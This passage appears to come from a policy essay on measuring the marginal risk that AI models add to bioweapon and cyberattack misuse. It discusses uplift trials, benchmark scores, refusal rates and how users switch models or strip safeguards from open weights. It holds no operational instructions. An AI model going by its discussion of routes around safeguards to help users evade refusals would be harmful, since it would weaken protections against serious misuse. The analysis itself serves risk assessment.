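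More recent reports use better models but fewer human controls. In September 2026 Anthropic described an exercise in which biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease with the help of Claude Mythos 5.1. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the exercise without the model. Hong and colleagues' participants had similar opinions about how they would do without AI, and those opinions changed with experience. Results from a group that attempted the exercise without AI would be much better evidence.

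OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies mainly on tests of the model by itself. Astra scored 55.8 per cent on virology troubleshooting questions, against an average of 22.1 per cent for experts. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used questions from the same test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with 2025 models. If a novice today copied Astra's answers, the advantage over using the internet without AI would rise from about 23 points to about 51. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat novices using them, so copying might well be the better strategy.

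OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 63.3 per cent on a test of practical laboratory know-how when refusals and cautious partial answers were marked as usual, and 90.0 per cent when all of them were counted as correct. Its caution therefore lowered its score by at most 27 points. OpenAI treats Astra as able to give meaningful help to novices, but calls this a precaution and accepts that further laboratory trials could change its view. Nobody appears to have published a trial as large as Hong and colleagues' with models from 2026.

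### Hacking needs no hands

Computer crime requires no laboratory work, so a gain in a model's ability can pass more directly to its user. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute with 157 people and models from 2025. AI made little significant difference to whether participants completed whole attacks. On the easiest of three attacks, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

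Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up three or more times. Aguirre and colleagues report that this made them less efficient. The trial had no group that used AI without safeguards, so it can't show whether refusals also stopped anyone from succeeding.

According to OpenAI, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A novice using a version without safeguards might do nearly as well as the model, while a novice with only the internet would still fail at the harder attacks. A safeguard on Astra could therefore prevent far more harm than the 2025 trial suggests.

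### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this kind of comparison central to the debate over open-weight models. They asked critics to show the marginal risk of these models, meaning how much the models increase the danger of misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology such as web search. Without that comparison, a critic can blame a model for providing information that has been in libraries for decades.

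*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing the added risk from open models. An analyst specifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Including defences is important because a workable plan does no harm if something still stops it at a later stage.

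Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse and concluded that existing studies did not clearly assess marginal risk for most of them. This lack of evidence does not show that the risk is low, and they asked for more research. They considered the risk low in a few cases, including the automated discovery of software flaws. That example now looks outdated, since OpenAI gives Astra its highest risk rating for much the same ability. Astra is a closed model, but open models tend to catch up. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that marginal risk would change as models and defences changed.

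The choice of baseline can also become an excuse. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and users can switch freely. If either model lacks safeguards, 100 people in 1,000 succeed at a dangerous task. If both have perfect safeguards, only the 40 who can do it with the internet alone succeed.

| Successes per 1,000 people | Company B unguarded | Company B guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Company A unguarded | 100 | 100 |
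| Company A guarded | 100 | 40 |

As long as A and B are both unguarded, each company can truthfully say that adding its own safeguard would prevent nothing. Each company's marginal risk is zero, but together they are responsible for 60 extra successes.

Developers can also make this excuse for each successive model. If every new model adds one percentage point to the success rate, each developer can call its own contribution negligible, even though six releases would raise the rate from 4 to 10 per cent.

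Anthropic partly avoids this problem by measuring biological uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. With a fixed baseline, all six points count, no matter how many competitors have contributed. Internet-only control groups work similarly, although most people no longer use an internet without AI.

A fixed baseline is right for tracking how much danger AI has added in total, but not for estimating what a single company's safeguard prevents today, because that safeguard can't limit people in 2026 to the tools of 2023. A regulator who can require safeguards from every company should compare the top left and bottom right cells of the table, which gives a benefit of 60.

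### When users go elsewhere

A company that counts dangerous answers only on its own service will miss users who switch to another, so its safeguard may only move harm elsewhere, as cloud seeding can move rain. Zhang and colleagues gave participants several companies' models at once, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing the answers. Users like these have a reason to try another model when one refuses.

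If the best alternative gives a success rate of A that is higher than I, the ceiling on what one company's safeguard can prevent falls from U − I to U − A. In the first example, an alternative model that raised users' success rate to 8 per cent would lower the ceiling from 60 successes per 1,000 to 20.

The alternative to a guarded model is sometimes another model from the same company. R&D World reports that Claude Fable 5.1, the guarded version of Mythos 5.1, passes flagged questions about life-science research to the weaker Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent on virology troubleshooting and Opus 5 scored 55 per cent. If Opus 5 answered everything, rerouting would lower the user's score by about 3 points, so most of the protection must come from Opus 5's own safeguards rather than its lower ability.

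A curious or impulsive user may give up after one refusal instead of switching models, and Aguirre and colleagues' participants lost time even when they persisted. Determined users are more likely to look for another model, and they probably account for much of the most serious harm. Trials could measure switching by letting the guarded group use any other public model, which would give a more realistic G than confining people to one.

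Open-weight models make switching hardest to prevent, because users can remove the safeguards and no company can withdraw the copies. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If unguarded models raise a novice's chance of success by one percentage point a month, and open models are six months behind, a safeguard on the best closed model can prevent at most 6 successes per 100 attempts. That ceiling applies to each new closed model while the gap lasts. Hospitals, software companies and governments can also use those six months to prepare for what the open models will be able to do.
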